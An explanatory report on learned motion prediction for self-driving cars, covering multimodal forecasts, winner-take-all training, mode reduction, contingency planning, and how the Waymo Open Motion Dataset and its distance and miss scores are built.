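# Safety assurance of learned motion prediction in self-driving cars: benchmarks, multiple forecasts and failure in rare interactions

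## What motion prediction does in a self-driving car

Motion prediction is the part of automated driving that forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because it cannot stop instantly. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared takes about seven seconds and 48 metres to stop, and a pedestrian can walk across the road in that time. Researchers also call the task motion forecasting or trajectory prediction, and the model that performs it is a predictor.

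The oldest predictors use simple physics, assuming that a road user will hold its present speed and direction, or its present rate of turn. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that such models need little computation and do well over short spans in simple surroundings, but ignore both the road layout and the other traffic. Models that learn from recorded driving have largely replaced them. Kai Wang, who directs the prediction team at Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, points out one advantage in Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*: nobody has to label the training data by hand, since the recordings show where everything went next.

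### One tenth of a second

Many self-driving systems are modular, meaning they split driving into stages and pass the output of each stage to the next. According to an undated description by Amazon Science, Zoox's robotaxi runs perception, prediction and planning in that order and recalculates its forecasts every tenth of a second. Suppose it is approaching a crossing at 50 km/h, with a pedestrian standing at the kerb and an oncoming car signalling a turn.

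The perception system uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to detect and classify each road user and track its velocity. Its output is essentially a list of boxes with positions, headings and speeds. The predictor combines these boxes with a stored map of lanes, crossings and signals. Zoox's version puts this information into a top-down image with about 60 layers, one of which might mark whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. A neural network uses the image to predict a set of weighted possible paths for every moving thing in the scene, even a dog near the crossing, up to eight seconds ahead.

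The planner then looks for a path that lets the robotaxi make progress and ride smoothly while keeping clear of where other road users are forecast to be. Control software converts the start of that path into steering and braking. By now the car has moved about 1.4 metres, new sensor data has arrived, and the cycle begins again. In this design, a forecast affects the car's motion only through the planner, which matters a good deal when deciding which forecast errors are dangerous.

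### The prediction task

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, write the task as a conditional probability distribution. For a road user *i* at time *t*, the predictor estimates

$$p(x_{i,t+1},\dots,x_{i,t+N}\mid C_t),\qquad C_t=\{X_{t-H},\dots,X_t,\,M_t,\,G_t\}$$

Here each *x* is a future state, such as a position, and *N* is the number of future time steps. The context *C* contains the observed states *X* of this road user and its neighbours over the last *H* steps, the road layout *M*, and traffic guidance *G*, such as lights and speed limits.

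The lengths of the history and the forecast vary between studies. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a widely used public collection of recorded driving, the predictor receives one second of history and must forecast the next eight seconds. At ten steps a second, that means 80 future positions for each road user. Bouzidi and colleagues used one second of history to forecast six seconds. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, used five seconds of history to forecast eleven.

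The output is a distribution because the same past motion can lead to several futures. A car approaching a junction may turn left or go straight on, and its last second of motion can look the same either way. A predictor trained to keep its average error small while giving only one path would tend to predict a path between the two roads, where no driver would go. Most predictors therefore give a few distinct paths, called modes, each with a probability and some spread around it, although the recording contains only the future that happened. Engineers call the set of modes a multimodal forecast, which is unrelated to the use of "multimodal" for combining text and images.

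### Marginal and joint prediction

A marginal forecast predicts each road user's future separately. It can take into account the neighbours' past motion but not their future motion. For *n* road users, Shi and colleagues write the marginal forecast as a product, *p*(s₁)*p*(s₂)…*p*(sₙ), and the joint forecast as a single distribution over all the futures, *p*(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

Suppose two cars meet at a gap between parked vehicles that is wide enough for only one, and each is equally likely to go first or to wait. Multiplying their separate, or marginal, forecasts puts a quarter of the probability on both cars entering the gap and another quarter on both waiting indefinitely. A joint forecast can put half on each of the two outcomes that drivers actually produce, in which one car goes first and the other waits. Each car's own forecast is 50–50 in both cases, so a test that scores one car at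 a time cannot distinguish the two predictors. In a crowded scene with many such pairs, a planner using marginal forecasts may have to guard against combinations that will never occur, or may miss that one driver's move depends on another's.

Baniodeh and colleagues built a joint predictor much like a language model, which generates the motion of eight road users one time step at a time. It draws each road user's move independently within a step, but each draw depends on all the moves in earlier steps, so a car that starts to yield can change what its neighbour does in the next step. One of the eight can be the self-driving car, so the same network can both forecast the traffic and propose the car's own path.

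Other people react to the self-driving car, so their future motion depends partly on a plan that the planner has yet to choose. Zoox was working on letting its planner query the predictor for how nearby road users would respond to each of several possible actions by the car.

### Open loop and closed loop

In open-loop evaluation, researchers compare a forecast with a recording that the forecast cannot influence. They show the predictor the first second of the recording, hide the rest, and measure how far the predicted paths lie from the real one. This test is easy to run and repeat, and the large public benchmarks use it. But Bouzidi and colleagues observe that the competitions ask for one forecast per road user at one instant, whereas a predictor in a car produces new forecasts continually. If the forecast it rated most likely for a pedestrian switched between crossing and waiting every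 tenth of a second, the predictor might score reasonably well at any single instant but could still make the car repeatedly brake and release.

In closed-loop evaluation, the car acts on the forecasts, either in simulation or on the road, and researchers judge the driving. If a bad forecast makes the car brake late, the next forecast starts from the position where the late braking left the car.

Sources differ on what counts as a closed-loop test. Bouzidi and colleagues ran their closed-loop tests in a simulator where the other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the test car did, so that every predictor would face the same traffic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this kind of replay open-loop simulation and reserves "closed loop" for simulations in which the traffic responds. A closed-loop result is therefore hard to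 interpret without knowing whether the other drivers reacted to the test car. If they did not, the test contains no negotiation, which is most of what makes a crowded junction hard.

### Which errors matter

A forecast error is dangerous only if it changes what the self-driving car does. For example, when a car ahead in the next lane is pulling away, the predictor might place it three metres short of where it will be in four seconds. The self-driving car's own lane is clear either way, so the planner chooses the same path and the error does no harm.

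A car two metres wide, centred in a lane 3.2 metres wide, has 60 centimetres to spare on each side. If the predictor forecasts that the pedestrian at the kerb will stop at the edge of the road, but the pedestrian comes half a metre further, the gap shrinks to 10 centimetres and the car has not slowed or moved over as it should have. The first mistake still adds six times as much to an average of distance errors as this one.

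Prediction errors can also make the car react when it should carry on. *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?* (Kapania, 2025), an engineering post from the robotaxi developer Motional, gives the example of a predictor that wrongly expects a neighbouring vehicle to cut in, which can cause an uncomfortable tap on the brakes. Harder braking could be dangerous if another car were close behind.

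Researchers can search recordings for the scenes where such errors would count. Bouzidi and colleagues looked for a conflict point, a place where the paths of the self-driving car and another road user cross or merge. Dividing each party's distance to that point by its speed gives an arrival time, τ, which changes from moment to moment. The filter takes the smallest gap between the two arrival times over the scene,

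$$\min_t\,\bigl|\tau_{\text{car}}(t)-\tau_{\text{other}}(t)\bigr|$$

and a small value means that the two would reach the point almost together. A car 30 metres away at 10 metres per second would arrive in 3 seconds; a pedestrian 4 metres away at 1.4 metres per second would arrive in about 2.9. The difference is a tenth of a second, and the scene is well worth testing. The car pulling away in the next lane has no conflict point, so the filter drops it. They needed a filter because most recorded scenes, in their dataset and in others, show steady driving or standing still. It does have a blind spot. A pedestrian who might have stepped out but stayed on the kerb never crosses the car's path, and the filter has nothing to find, even though a car passing close by depended on that forecast too.

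### Where forecasting sits in current systems

Some self-driving cars have no separate predictor that an engineer could take out and test. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes the range of designs from General Motors' perspective. It runs from modular pipelines to a single network that turns sensor data into steering or a path, and the designs in between learn as a whole but keep some readable intermediate outputs. People use "end-to-end" loosely across this range. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, uses it to mean training in which error signals travel back from the driving output through every component, so a system with distinct modules can also be end-to-end.

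Zoox still had a prediction team in June 2026, and it worked closely with the planner team, according to a job advertisement reproduced in ResumeGeni's *Software Engineer* (2026). The truck developer Torc keeps perception, prediction and planning as modules but trains them end to end by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) and puts rule-based guardrails around them. Kapania writes that Motional's forecasting networks used to feed a separate rule-based planner and now increasingly propose paths for the company's own car.

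Waymo has merged the two jobs further, in a component called the World Decoder that both predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). The forecasts remain visible as outputs, listed as "agent predictions" beside "driving actions" in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits, traffic law and the risk of collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios also observed that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with Waymo's head start.

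Tesla takes the opposite view. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk by the head of Tesla's AI team, describes one large network that takes in camera images and other sensor data and outputs the next action, with no explicit perception stage. Elluswamy argues that the interface between perception and planning loses information, especially about uncertainty, and that nobody can write code for how to weigh a puddle against a brief move into an empty oncoming lane. Engineers can still prompt the network for objects, road boundaries or an explanation in words, but Elluswamy calls those outputs auxiliary. In one clip from the talk, a car ahead spins towards a barrier, and the Tesla brakes at roughly 4 metres per second squared before that car hits the barrier and bounces back into the lane. The network therefore still forecasts in some form, though it need not have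 produced a list of weighted paths that anyone could inspect, and this is a single clip chosen by the company.

Nvidia, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, runs both kinds of system side by side. A classical stack and a newer reasoning model each generate a path, and an arbitration layer picks between the two paths in real time, according to Nikkei Business's report on the *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit 2026*.

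These companies are all describing their own products, often to investors or customers. Understanding AI suspects that the real differences are smaller than either side admits, and notes that even Wayve, a British developer that promotes a single-network approach, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram. That seems right about the training methods, but the difference between a visible output and an internal one is still large for anyone who has to test the forecasts.

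### What safety assurance requires of a predictor

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a single component, engineers must specify what it has to do and in what conditions, work out how it can fail and how each failure would affect the driving, and show that the harmful failures are rare enough or that other safeguards catch them. Industry standards govern how engineers make this case.

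Agarwal says the main strength of modular designs is that engineers can test each module on its own, but prediction is harder to test than perception. An engineer can compare perception's list of objects with the scene and count what is missing. If a predictor gives a pedestrian a 10% chance of stepping out and the pedestrian stays put, the forecast may still have been good. Only a large number of similar cases would show whether about one in ten such pedestrians step out, and nobody has that many for rare situations. Testing the module alone also tends to overstate its performance. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that benchmarks usually supply clean inputs, whereas a predictor in a car receives inputs that contain perception's mistakes, and that a better prediction module does not necessarily make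 a better system.

With a single network like Tesla's, engineers can test the forecasts they extract from it, but a correct auxiliary forecast does not prove that the network used it to choose the action. A checking layer like Waymo's reduces this problem but does not remove it, because checking whether a path will lead to a collision in three seconds also requires a forecast of where other road users will be. Waymo calls the layer independent but also says that the World Decoder generates signals for validating paths, so it is unclear whether one wrong forecast could affect both the choice of path and the check on it.

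Developers' experience with the standard scores is mixed. Kapania reports that better aggregate scores at Motional did not always bring better driving on the road. Baniodeh and colleagues found that as their models grew, simulated driving improved along with the training score. Both can be true, because the average score over Baniodeh and colleagues' 541 million training examples can improve a great deal while the predictor gets no better at the few in which a child runs out between parked cars. It is therefore unclear whether accuracy on a public benchmark is any guide to how a predictor will perform in a rare or crowded interaction.

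## Forecasting several possible futures

Suppose a self-driving car, in a country where people drive on the right, is about to turn left at a junction and an oncoming car is signalling right. Most drivers who signal right then turn, but a few forgot to cancel the signal or plan to turn at the next street. A sensible forecast might have two modes, "turn right" with a probability of 0.90 and "go straight" with 0.10. The oncoming car will cross the self-driving car's path if it goes straight, but not if it turns, because the side road has two lanes in that direction and each car can take its own.

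The predictor has to produce those two paths and those two numbers from at most a few seconds of motion. It has to learn to do this from recordings that show only the one path each car took.

### A forecast as a mixture of paths

Most predictors express the forecast as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, describe it as the de facto standard. With *K* modes, the probability density of a future path *y* is

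$$p(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\bigl(y^{(t)}\mid \hat y_k^{(t)},\Sigma_k^{(t)}\bigr)$$

Here ŷ is the position that mode *k* gives for time step *t*, Σ is the spread around that position, and p̂ is the mode's probability. For the oncoming car, *K* could be 2. Each mode would have its own list of positions, with a spread that is usually wider at later time steps.

The product over time steps makes errors within one mode independent from one step to the next. In reality, a car two metres ahead of the forecast after three seconds will probably still be ahead after four. A mixture can only represent this correlation by adding modes, such as a fast right turn and a slow one, so a single manoeuvre may need several modes.

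*RetroMotion* (2025) lets the network learn the shape of the spread instead of assuming a bell curve. The learned shapes were close to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Other predictors estimate the probability that each cell in a grid over the road will be occupied, instead of predicting paths. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that cell size limits the accuracy of these forecasts.

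### Anchors and learned queries

Early multimodal predictors started from a fixed set of paths. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019) uses typical paths, called anchors, that are the same for every scene. Its network gives each anchor a probability, shifts the anchor's points to fit the scene, and adds a spread around each point. One pass through the network produces the whole mixture of possible paths. *MultiPath* made more accurate forecasts than methods that draw random samples, with about a tenth as many paths.

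Most of the paths in a fixed set of anchors are irrelevant at any given junction. *MultiPath++* (2021) therefore replaced the anchors with learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that training adjusts. Each mode has one embedding, which the network turns into a path that suits the scene.

The Motion Transformer, from 2022, partly returned to fixed points. According to *ControlMTR* (2024), it applies K-means, an algorithm that groups data around *K* centres, to the end points of all recorded paths. Each resulting centre, called an "intention point", serves as a query, an input the network uses to gather information relevant to a path ending near that point. These points gave better results than an evenly spaced 8 × 8 grid, according to *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025).

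In any scene, many intention points still fall off the road. ControlMTR moves them onto lanes that the road user can legally reach. This should help with ordinary traffic, but the method doesn't cover the kind of place a wrong-way driver is heading for.

*Wayformer* (2022) and the Motion Transformer both start with 64 modes, which Wu and colleagues give as the usual number. Benchmarks and planners normally take five or six.

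### Winner-take-all training

For the oncoming car, a predictor limited to one path would tend towards an average path, a tenth of the way from the right turn to the straight route. Allowing it to predict several paths, or modes, does not solve this by itself. When training maximises the likelihood of the full mixture, each mode moves towards the recorded path in proportion to its share of the credit for predicting it. At the start of training, the modes lie close together and share the credit almost equally, so they can all drift to the same average path, a failure known as mode collapse.

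Winner-take-all training updates only the mode nearest to the recorded path *y*\*:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\hat p_{k^*}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\mathcal N\bigl(y^{*(t)}\mid\hat y_{k^*}^{(t)},\Sigma_{k^*}^{(t)}\bigr),\qquad k^*=\arg\min_j\lVert\hat y_j-y^*\rVert$$

The first term raises the winning mode's probability, and the second moves only that mode's path towards the recorded one. Suppose there are two modes, one leaning slightly to the right. Each recording of a right turn moves that mode's path, and each recording of a car going straight moves the other's, so the two paths separate.

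Wu and colleagues set the gradient of the loss to zero and show that this process ends with each mode's path at the mean of the recorded paths assigned to it, as in K-means. Their derivation leaves out the scene. A real network produces different modes for different scenes, so the match with K-means is exact only among examples that the network treats alike, though it still explains a good deal about what goes wrong.

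### Split modes and unreliable probabilities

With two modes and two behaviours, the winner-take-all probabilities are correct, with one mode winning 90% of the examples and the other 10%. With 64 modes, K-means divides each behaviour into many pieces, and the probability of each piece is only the share of examples that fall in it.

Suppose 60 of the 64 modes predict a right turn, each with probability 0.015, and the other four predict going straight, each with probability 0.025. The five most probable modes are then the four straight paths and one right turn. If the software keeps only those five and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, the probability of going straight rises from 10% to 87%, and the self-driving car waits for a car that had a 90% chance of turning right in the full forecast.

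The opposite error is more dangerous. Cars that go straight at different speeds end up tens of metres apart, so the network may use many modes to cover going straight. If 54 modes split the probability of going straight and ten split the probability of turning right, the top five are all right turns and leave out the hazard. The network's total probability for going straight is 0.10 in both cases.

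Wu and colleagues saw this in a small two-dimensional test with three true clusters, where the three most probable winner-take-all modes missed one cluster completely. Their remedy is one further round of training that changes only the probabilities. In place of a single winner, each mode receives a share of the credit for the recorded path:

$$w_k=\frac{\hat p_k\,p(y^*\mid k)}{\sum_j\hat p_j\,p(y^*\mid j)}$$

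Neighbouring modes now support one another, and in the small test the top three covered all three clusters. The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy does not yet work reliably. With the five most probable modes kept, it cut Wayformer's final position error by 31% on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. On the Waymo dataset it cut the error by only 6%, and the share of cases in which all five modes missed the true path rose from 70% to 76%.

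Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for different problems. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, use it to mean near-duplicate modes and say that winner-take-all training often causes it. Wu and colleagues use it to mean all the modes shrinking to one path, and say that the same training prevents it. A predictor whose modes don't all shrink to one path can still produce near-duplicates.

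### Drawing samples instead

Some predictors have no fixed list of modes. They generate one possible future at a time, using random draws, and repeat.

In *MotionLM*, Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) treat motion like text, as Baniodeh and colleagues did later. MotionLM's vocabulary has 169 motion tokens, made from 13 steps in each of two directions, and a "zero" token repeats the previous movement. The network learns to predict the next recorded token from the scene and all the earlier tokens. To forecast eight seconds, it draws one token per road user for each half-second, or 16 per road user. If an early draw has the oncoming car braking, a right turn becomes more likely in later draws.

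This design does not average different futures together, because the network can assign a probability of 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another. It also does not need winner-take-all training, and the share of samples containing a given future directly estimates that future's probability. Its weakness is that small errors can build up, because the network always receives the true earlier tokens in training but has to continue from its own samples in use.

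A diffusion model forecasts by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step until a plausible path is left. It learns to do this by recovering recorded paths that have had noise added to them. Different starting noise can lead to a different future. *MotionDiffuser* (2023) forecasts several road users together, so that their paths fit one another. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 noise-removal steps to produce ten futures for the traffic around the car.

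All those steps take time. RetroMotion reports a delay of 409 milliseconds for MotionDiffuser and about 60 for its own design. Zoox's robotaxi needs a new forecast every 100 milliseconds. Although a diffusion model can represent many futures, the samples it produces may not include them. Meng and colleagues found that their samples lacked variety in some scenes, which they attributed to the training loss.

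### From many paths to a few

Planners must run in real time, and each extra mode for each road user adds computation. Developers therefore reduce the 64 modes, or hundreds of samples, to a handful. The simplest method is to keep the most probable paths. Non-maximum suppression also favors the most probable paths but skips any that are too close to one already kept. A third method, merging, groups paths by endpoint and replaces each group with its weighted average.

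Wu and colleagues compared these methods on three predictors. The results for Wayformer, reduced from 64 modes to five, were:

| Method | nuScenes: final error | nuScenes: missed | Waymo: final error | Waymo: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most probable | 8.3 m | 71% | 11.0 m | 70% |
| Suppress near-duplicates | 7.0 m | 64% | 10.8 m | 68% |
| Merge | 3.1 m | 63% | 5.0 m | 76% |
| Train with only five modes | 3.0 m | 58% | 3.7 m | 62% |

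The final error is the distance from the true end point to the nearest of the five forecasts. These errors are several times larger than the 1.1 metres that Seff and colleagues list for Wayformer on Waymo's own benchmark. That benchmark allows six forecasts and also averages in errors at shorter time horizons. The differences between rows therefore matter more than the absolute errors.

Merging more than halves the error on the Waymo data but misses more often than either selection method. A plausible reason is that merging reintroduces averaging. The mean of several paths may be fairly near all of them but not close enough to any of them to count as a hit.

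A rare future can be lost at several points in this process, starting with sampling. If going straight has a probability of 0.10 and the predictor draws ten independent samples, there is a 35% chance that none of them goes straight. At a probability of 0.001, even 512 samples miss it 60% of the time. Seff and colleagues drew up to 512 samples from each of eight separately trained copies of their network, or about 4,100 in all. At that probability, roughly four would go straight, and those four could still be lost when the samples are reduced to six modes.

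Merging can also erase a path that the predictor produced. If a straight path with a probability of 0.001 joins a group of right turns with a combined probability of 0.2, and the group's average end point is 60 metres from the end of the straight path, that average moves by 30 centimetres. The planner then receives no sign that the oncoming car might go straight.

### Decoding modes in sequence

Training with five modes from the start gave the best results in the table, but in such a small set, any duplicate takes the place of a different possible future. Zhou and colleagues argue that duplicates arise because most networks produce all their modes at once, without regard to one another. Their predictor, ModeSeq, produces modes one after another and bases each new one partly on those before it, so if one mode is a right turn, the next can cover something else.

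They also changed the training rule. Winner-take-all rewards the mode nearest to the recorded path, wherever it is in the list. Early-match-take-all rewards the first mode within a set distance of that path and treats all the others as wrong, even those slightly closer. The model therefore learns to put a likely future first and is not rewarded for repeating it in later modes. If no mode is close enough, training uses winner-take-all instead.

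With the same network, the new rule improved two scores slightly. The miss rate fell from 15.0% to 14.6%, and mean average precision, which rewards high confidence in the right mode, rose from 0.409 to 0.420. The average distance error grew by about a centimetre. Each recording contains only one future, so these scores cannot confirm that the driver might really have followed the extra modes.

Producing six modes one by one took 143 milliseconds, compared with 69 for a similar predictor that produces them together. A later version, Parallel ModeSeq, computes all the modes in one pass but prevents each from using information from those after it in the sequence. It takes about 48 milliseconds.

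### Forecasts that collide with each other

A pedestrian may also be about to cross the side road. Marginal forecasts might give the oncoming car a 0.9 chance of turning right and the pedestrian a 0.9 chance of crossing. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives a 0.81 chance that the car hits the pedestrian. The driver will probably start to turn and then wait, with the back of the car still in the junction. Neither forecast includes that stop, and the self-driving car may need to plan around it.

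Checking every combination of modes is impractical, since eight road users with six modes each have 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible joint futures. Zhou and colleagues add that confidence scores for individual road users do not give a reliable ranking of whole scenes.

In *SHARP*, Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) forecast several possible paths for each road user separately, then placed all the paths in a common map frame and used the network to adjust them to one another. The output is a small number of "worlds", each with one path per road user. They counted a potential collision whenever two road users in the same world came within two metres at the same moment. On validation scenes from Argoverse 2, another public dataset, combining the separate forecasts without adjustment produced 5,533 potential collisions. The joint adjustment reduced this to 973, a fall of 82%.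 The recordings themselves contained none.

The remaining 973 are physically implausible futures that a planner could still receive. The count may be too low, because the forecasts represent each car as a single point. Two cars 4.5 metres long could overlap nose to tail by a metre and still have their centres 3.5 metres apart.

Other predictors show smaller gains, although the measures differ. Seff and colleagues found 38% more overlaps when their model left out interaction between road users. RetroMotion's overlap rate fell only from 22% to 20% when joint forecasts replaced separate ones, but its mean average precision rose much more, from 0.18 to 0.24. Joint prediction helps, but it does not guarantee compatible paths.

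### What the planner does with the modes

Adding numbers to the junction example shows how much the planner's design matters. The oncoming car is 42 metres from the crossing point and moving at 14 metres per second, so it would arrive in 3 seconds. The self-driving car is 10 metres short of the oncoming lane and moving at 5 metres per second. At that speed, it would enter the lane after 2 seconds and clear it after 3.6. If the oncoming car goes straight and neither car brakes, they collide.

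Some planners use only the most likely mode of the forecast, which Meng and colleagues criticise because it discards the other possible futures. In this example, such a planner assumes that the other car will turn right, so it keeps its own speed. Later forecasts may still correct this mistake. A driver turning right has to slow down, and at 3 metres per second squared would need to start braking after about one second. If the car is still doing 14 metres per second after 1.5 seconds, it is probably going straight, and the most likely mode changes. By then the self-driving car is 2.5 metres from the oncoming lane and must immediately brake at 5 metres per second squared to stop in time.

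**Contingency planning.** A contingency planner prepares a separate plan for each mode but makes all the plans begin in the same way. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) states this as a constraint on the controls *u*, meaning the steering and acceleration:

$$u_{k,s}=u_{k,s'}\quad\text{for all modes } s,s' \text{ and all steps } k\le k_b$$

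Up to the branching time *k_b*, the self-driving car follows one plan that is safe for every mode. After that, it follows the branch that matches what the other driver is doing. With a branching time of 1.5 seconds, the self-driving car could begin by slowing at 1 metre per second squared, which would bring it to 3.5 metres per second with 3.6 metres left to stop in. If the oncoming car has started to brake by then, the self-driving car speeds up again and completes its turn about 0.4 seconds late. If not, the self-driving car brakes at 1.7 metres per second squared and stops comfortably short of the lane.

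This depends on the evidence arriving by the branching time. If a driver brakes late for the turn, or the tracker is slow to register the braking, the car chooses a branch too soon. For this reason, the 2025 method adjusts the branching time to the situation.

Other planners use similar designs. *CogDrive* (2025) pairs a short emergency path that is safe for all modes with a longer path for the mode that best fits events. *CoPlanner* (2025) starts all its candidate plans with the same safety-checked segment. Meng and colleagues make a single plan against all ten of their samples and, at each moment they check, apply a penalty based on the sample in which the car comes closest to a collision.

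If the predictor gives "go straight" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.10, the single-mode planner behaves as before. A contingency planner that requires every branch to be safe still slows down. A contingency planner that weights outcomes by probability compares a 0.4-second delay with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash. It slows down as long as its penalty for a crash is larger than its penalty for about seven minutes of delay, as it would be in any sensible planner.

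The weighting therefore makes little difference here, provided that the "straight" mode reaches the planner. If the predictor passes on only its top five modes, or the planner ignores modes with a probability below 1%, the contingency planner has no "straight" branch and keeps its speed, as the single-mode planner does.

Keeping every unlikely future also causes problems. Wu and colleagues warn that too many improbable forecasts can make a car brake abruptly in normal traffic, and at a busy junction some one-in-a-thousand future will block almost any path. Developers therefore have to choose a probability below which the car ignores a forecast, so the small probabilities need to be accurate. If one in ten such drivers goes straight but the predictor gives that a probability of 0.001, a car that ignores the forecast will have to make an emergency stop on about one turn in ten. Even if 0.001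 is correct, a fleet that makes 10,000 of these turns a day will meet about ten drivers a day who go straight.

Zhou and colleagues do not require their confidence scores to add up to one, on the grounds that planners need only the ranking. The ranking is enough for a planner that follows the highest-ranked forecast, but a planner that ignores unlikely futures also needs their probabilities, because "go straight" could rank second with a probability of 0.10 or 0.001.

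### Forecasts that depend on the plan

So far the oncoming driver's choice has not depended on what the self-driving car does. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, calls this passive contingency planning. In active contingency planning, the forecast changes with the plan. For example, the oncoming driver may slow down if the self-driving car edges into the junction.

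Recorded traffic can mislead a predictor about how other drivers will respond to the self-driving car. Seff and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car stopped behind another car. In recordings, when the rear car moves off, the front car has nearly always moved off too. A predictor that takes the rear car's whole future path as an input can learn this pattern and forecast that the front car will move if the self-driving car plans to drive forward. The plan then looks safe, and the self-driving car runs into the front car.

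Their own model avoids this error by letting each move depend only on earlier moves. They also tested a version that could use the other road user's whole future path. It scored 0.427 on a variant of mean average precision, while the version limited to earlier moves, which is safer to plan with, scored 0.410.

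## Benchmarks built from recorded driving

Seff and colleagues' riskier model scored better than their safer one on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), one of the main tests for new predictors since 2021. How well such a ranking reflects safety depends on which scenes the dataset contains, how the scores work and how accurate the recordings are.

### How Waymo made the dataset

Most recorded driving is uneventful, and even a crude predictor does well on it. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Waymo and Google searched for harder cases by running database queries on a collection of driving data that was orders of magnitude larger than the final dataset. A query might select two road users whose paths crossed within a few seconds of each other, at a given angle. The team searched for merges, lane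 changes, unprotected turns (turns across traffic with no signal to hold it back), other turns at intersections, close encounters, hard acceleration, and meetings between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists.

Each result became a 20-second clip with the interaction near the middle. WOMD contains 103,354 clips, or 574 hours, covering 1,750 km of road in San Francisco, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Detroit and Seattle. The data include the position, size, heading and velocity of each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in view, recorded ten times a second, along with the lanes, crossings, stop signs and traffic signals. About 46% of the scenes have more than 32 road users.

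Because the team chose WOMD's clips for their content, a miss rate on the dataset does not estimate how often a predictor fails per kilometre of driving. Unusual kinds of encounter that nobody thought to search for appear in the dataset only by chance.

Labelling this much data by hand would have cost too much, so an offline perception system did it in three steps. A detector finds objects in each lidar frame, a tracker links the detections over time, and another network refines each object's boxes using all the frames in which the object appears. The computer in a car has less time and cannot use later frames. To check the labels, the team had three more people relabel five clips from a related Waymo dataset. The offline system's position errors were similar to the differences between human labellers, and clearly smaller than the errors of a baseline on-board detector.

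Waymo released the clips in March 2021. Later versions added lidar data, image features and map details, but no new driving. Some clips were recorded with a person driving and others with the car driving itself, and Waymo says on its *Motion* page that the data do not mark which is which. Researchers therefore cannot separate traffic reacting to a human driver from traffic reacting to software.

### Standard and interactive splits

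Waymo uses 70% of the clips for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. All clips from one car on one day go into the same set, which keeps near-identical scenes from appearing in both training and testing. Software then cuts the clips into windows of about nine seconds. *IMPACT* (2025), which presents a later predictor, lists 486,995 training examples, but these come from only about 72,000 clips because each training clip yields seven overlapping windows.

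In the standard split, a predictor must forecast up to eight road users per scene. The selection favours those that turn or change speed, and includes at least two of each type where possible. In the interactive split, the predictor must forecast only the two road users that the query found, in windows centred on their encounter. In the validation set of the interactive split, 77.5% of the pairs are two vehicles, 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% a vehicle and a cyclist.

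Ettinger and colleagues checked that these pairs are more closely linked. They gave a predictor one road user's true future and measured how much its forecast for the other changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence exceeded 10 for 73% of pairs in the interactive split and 48% in the standard one. Still, most of the traffic in any scene has little to do with a given road user. *IMPACT* used software to label how each neighbour related to the road user being forecast. The software classed 89% of neighbours as "ignored" and only 4% as "yielding".

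Other public datasets involve different compromises. nuScenes has 5.5 hours of driving from two cities, sampled twice a second, and its benchmark covers six-second forecasts of vehicles only. INTERACTION has 16.5 hours of drone video from hand-picked places, such as roundabouts, in six cities across four countries, and its forecasts are three seconds long. Argoverse 2, which Meng and colleagues used alongside WOMD, has 250,000 scenarios. WOMD's advantages are its eight-second forecasts, its three types of road user and its marked interacting pairs.

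### Distance errors and misses

An entrant in Waymo's benchmark may submit up to six forecast paths for each road user, each with a confidence. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page sets out the scores. Two of them measure distance, where *y*\* is the recorded path and ŷ is the path that mode *k* gives:

$$\text{minADE}=\min_k\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat y_k^{(t)}-y^{*(t)}\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_k\lVert\hat y_k^{(T)}-y^{*(T)}\rVert$$

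Suppose the oncoming car from the junction example went straight at a steady 14 metres per second. The predictor's "go straight" path followed the right line at 13.8 metres per second, so it fell 20 centimetres further behind the real car every second. After eight seconds the gap was 1.6 metres, which is the minFDE. The average gap over the 16 half-second positions that entrants submit was 0.85 metres, which is the minADE. The "turn right" path was much further off, but it doesn't affect either score because both use only the path with the smallest error.

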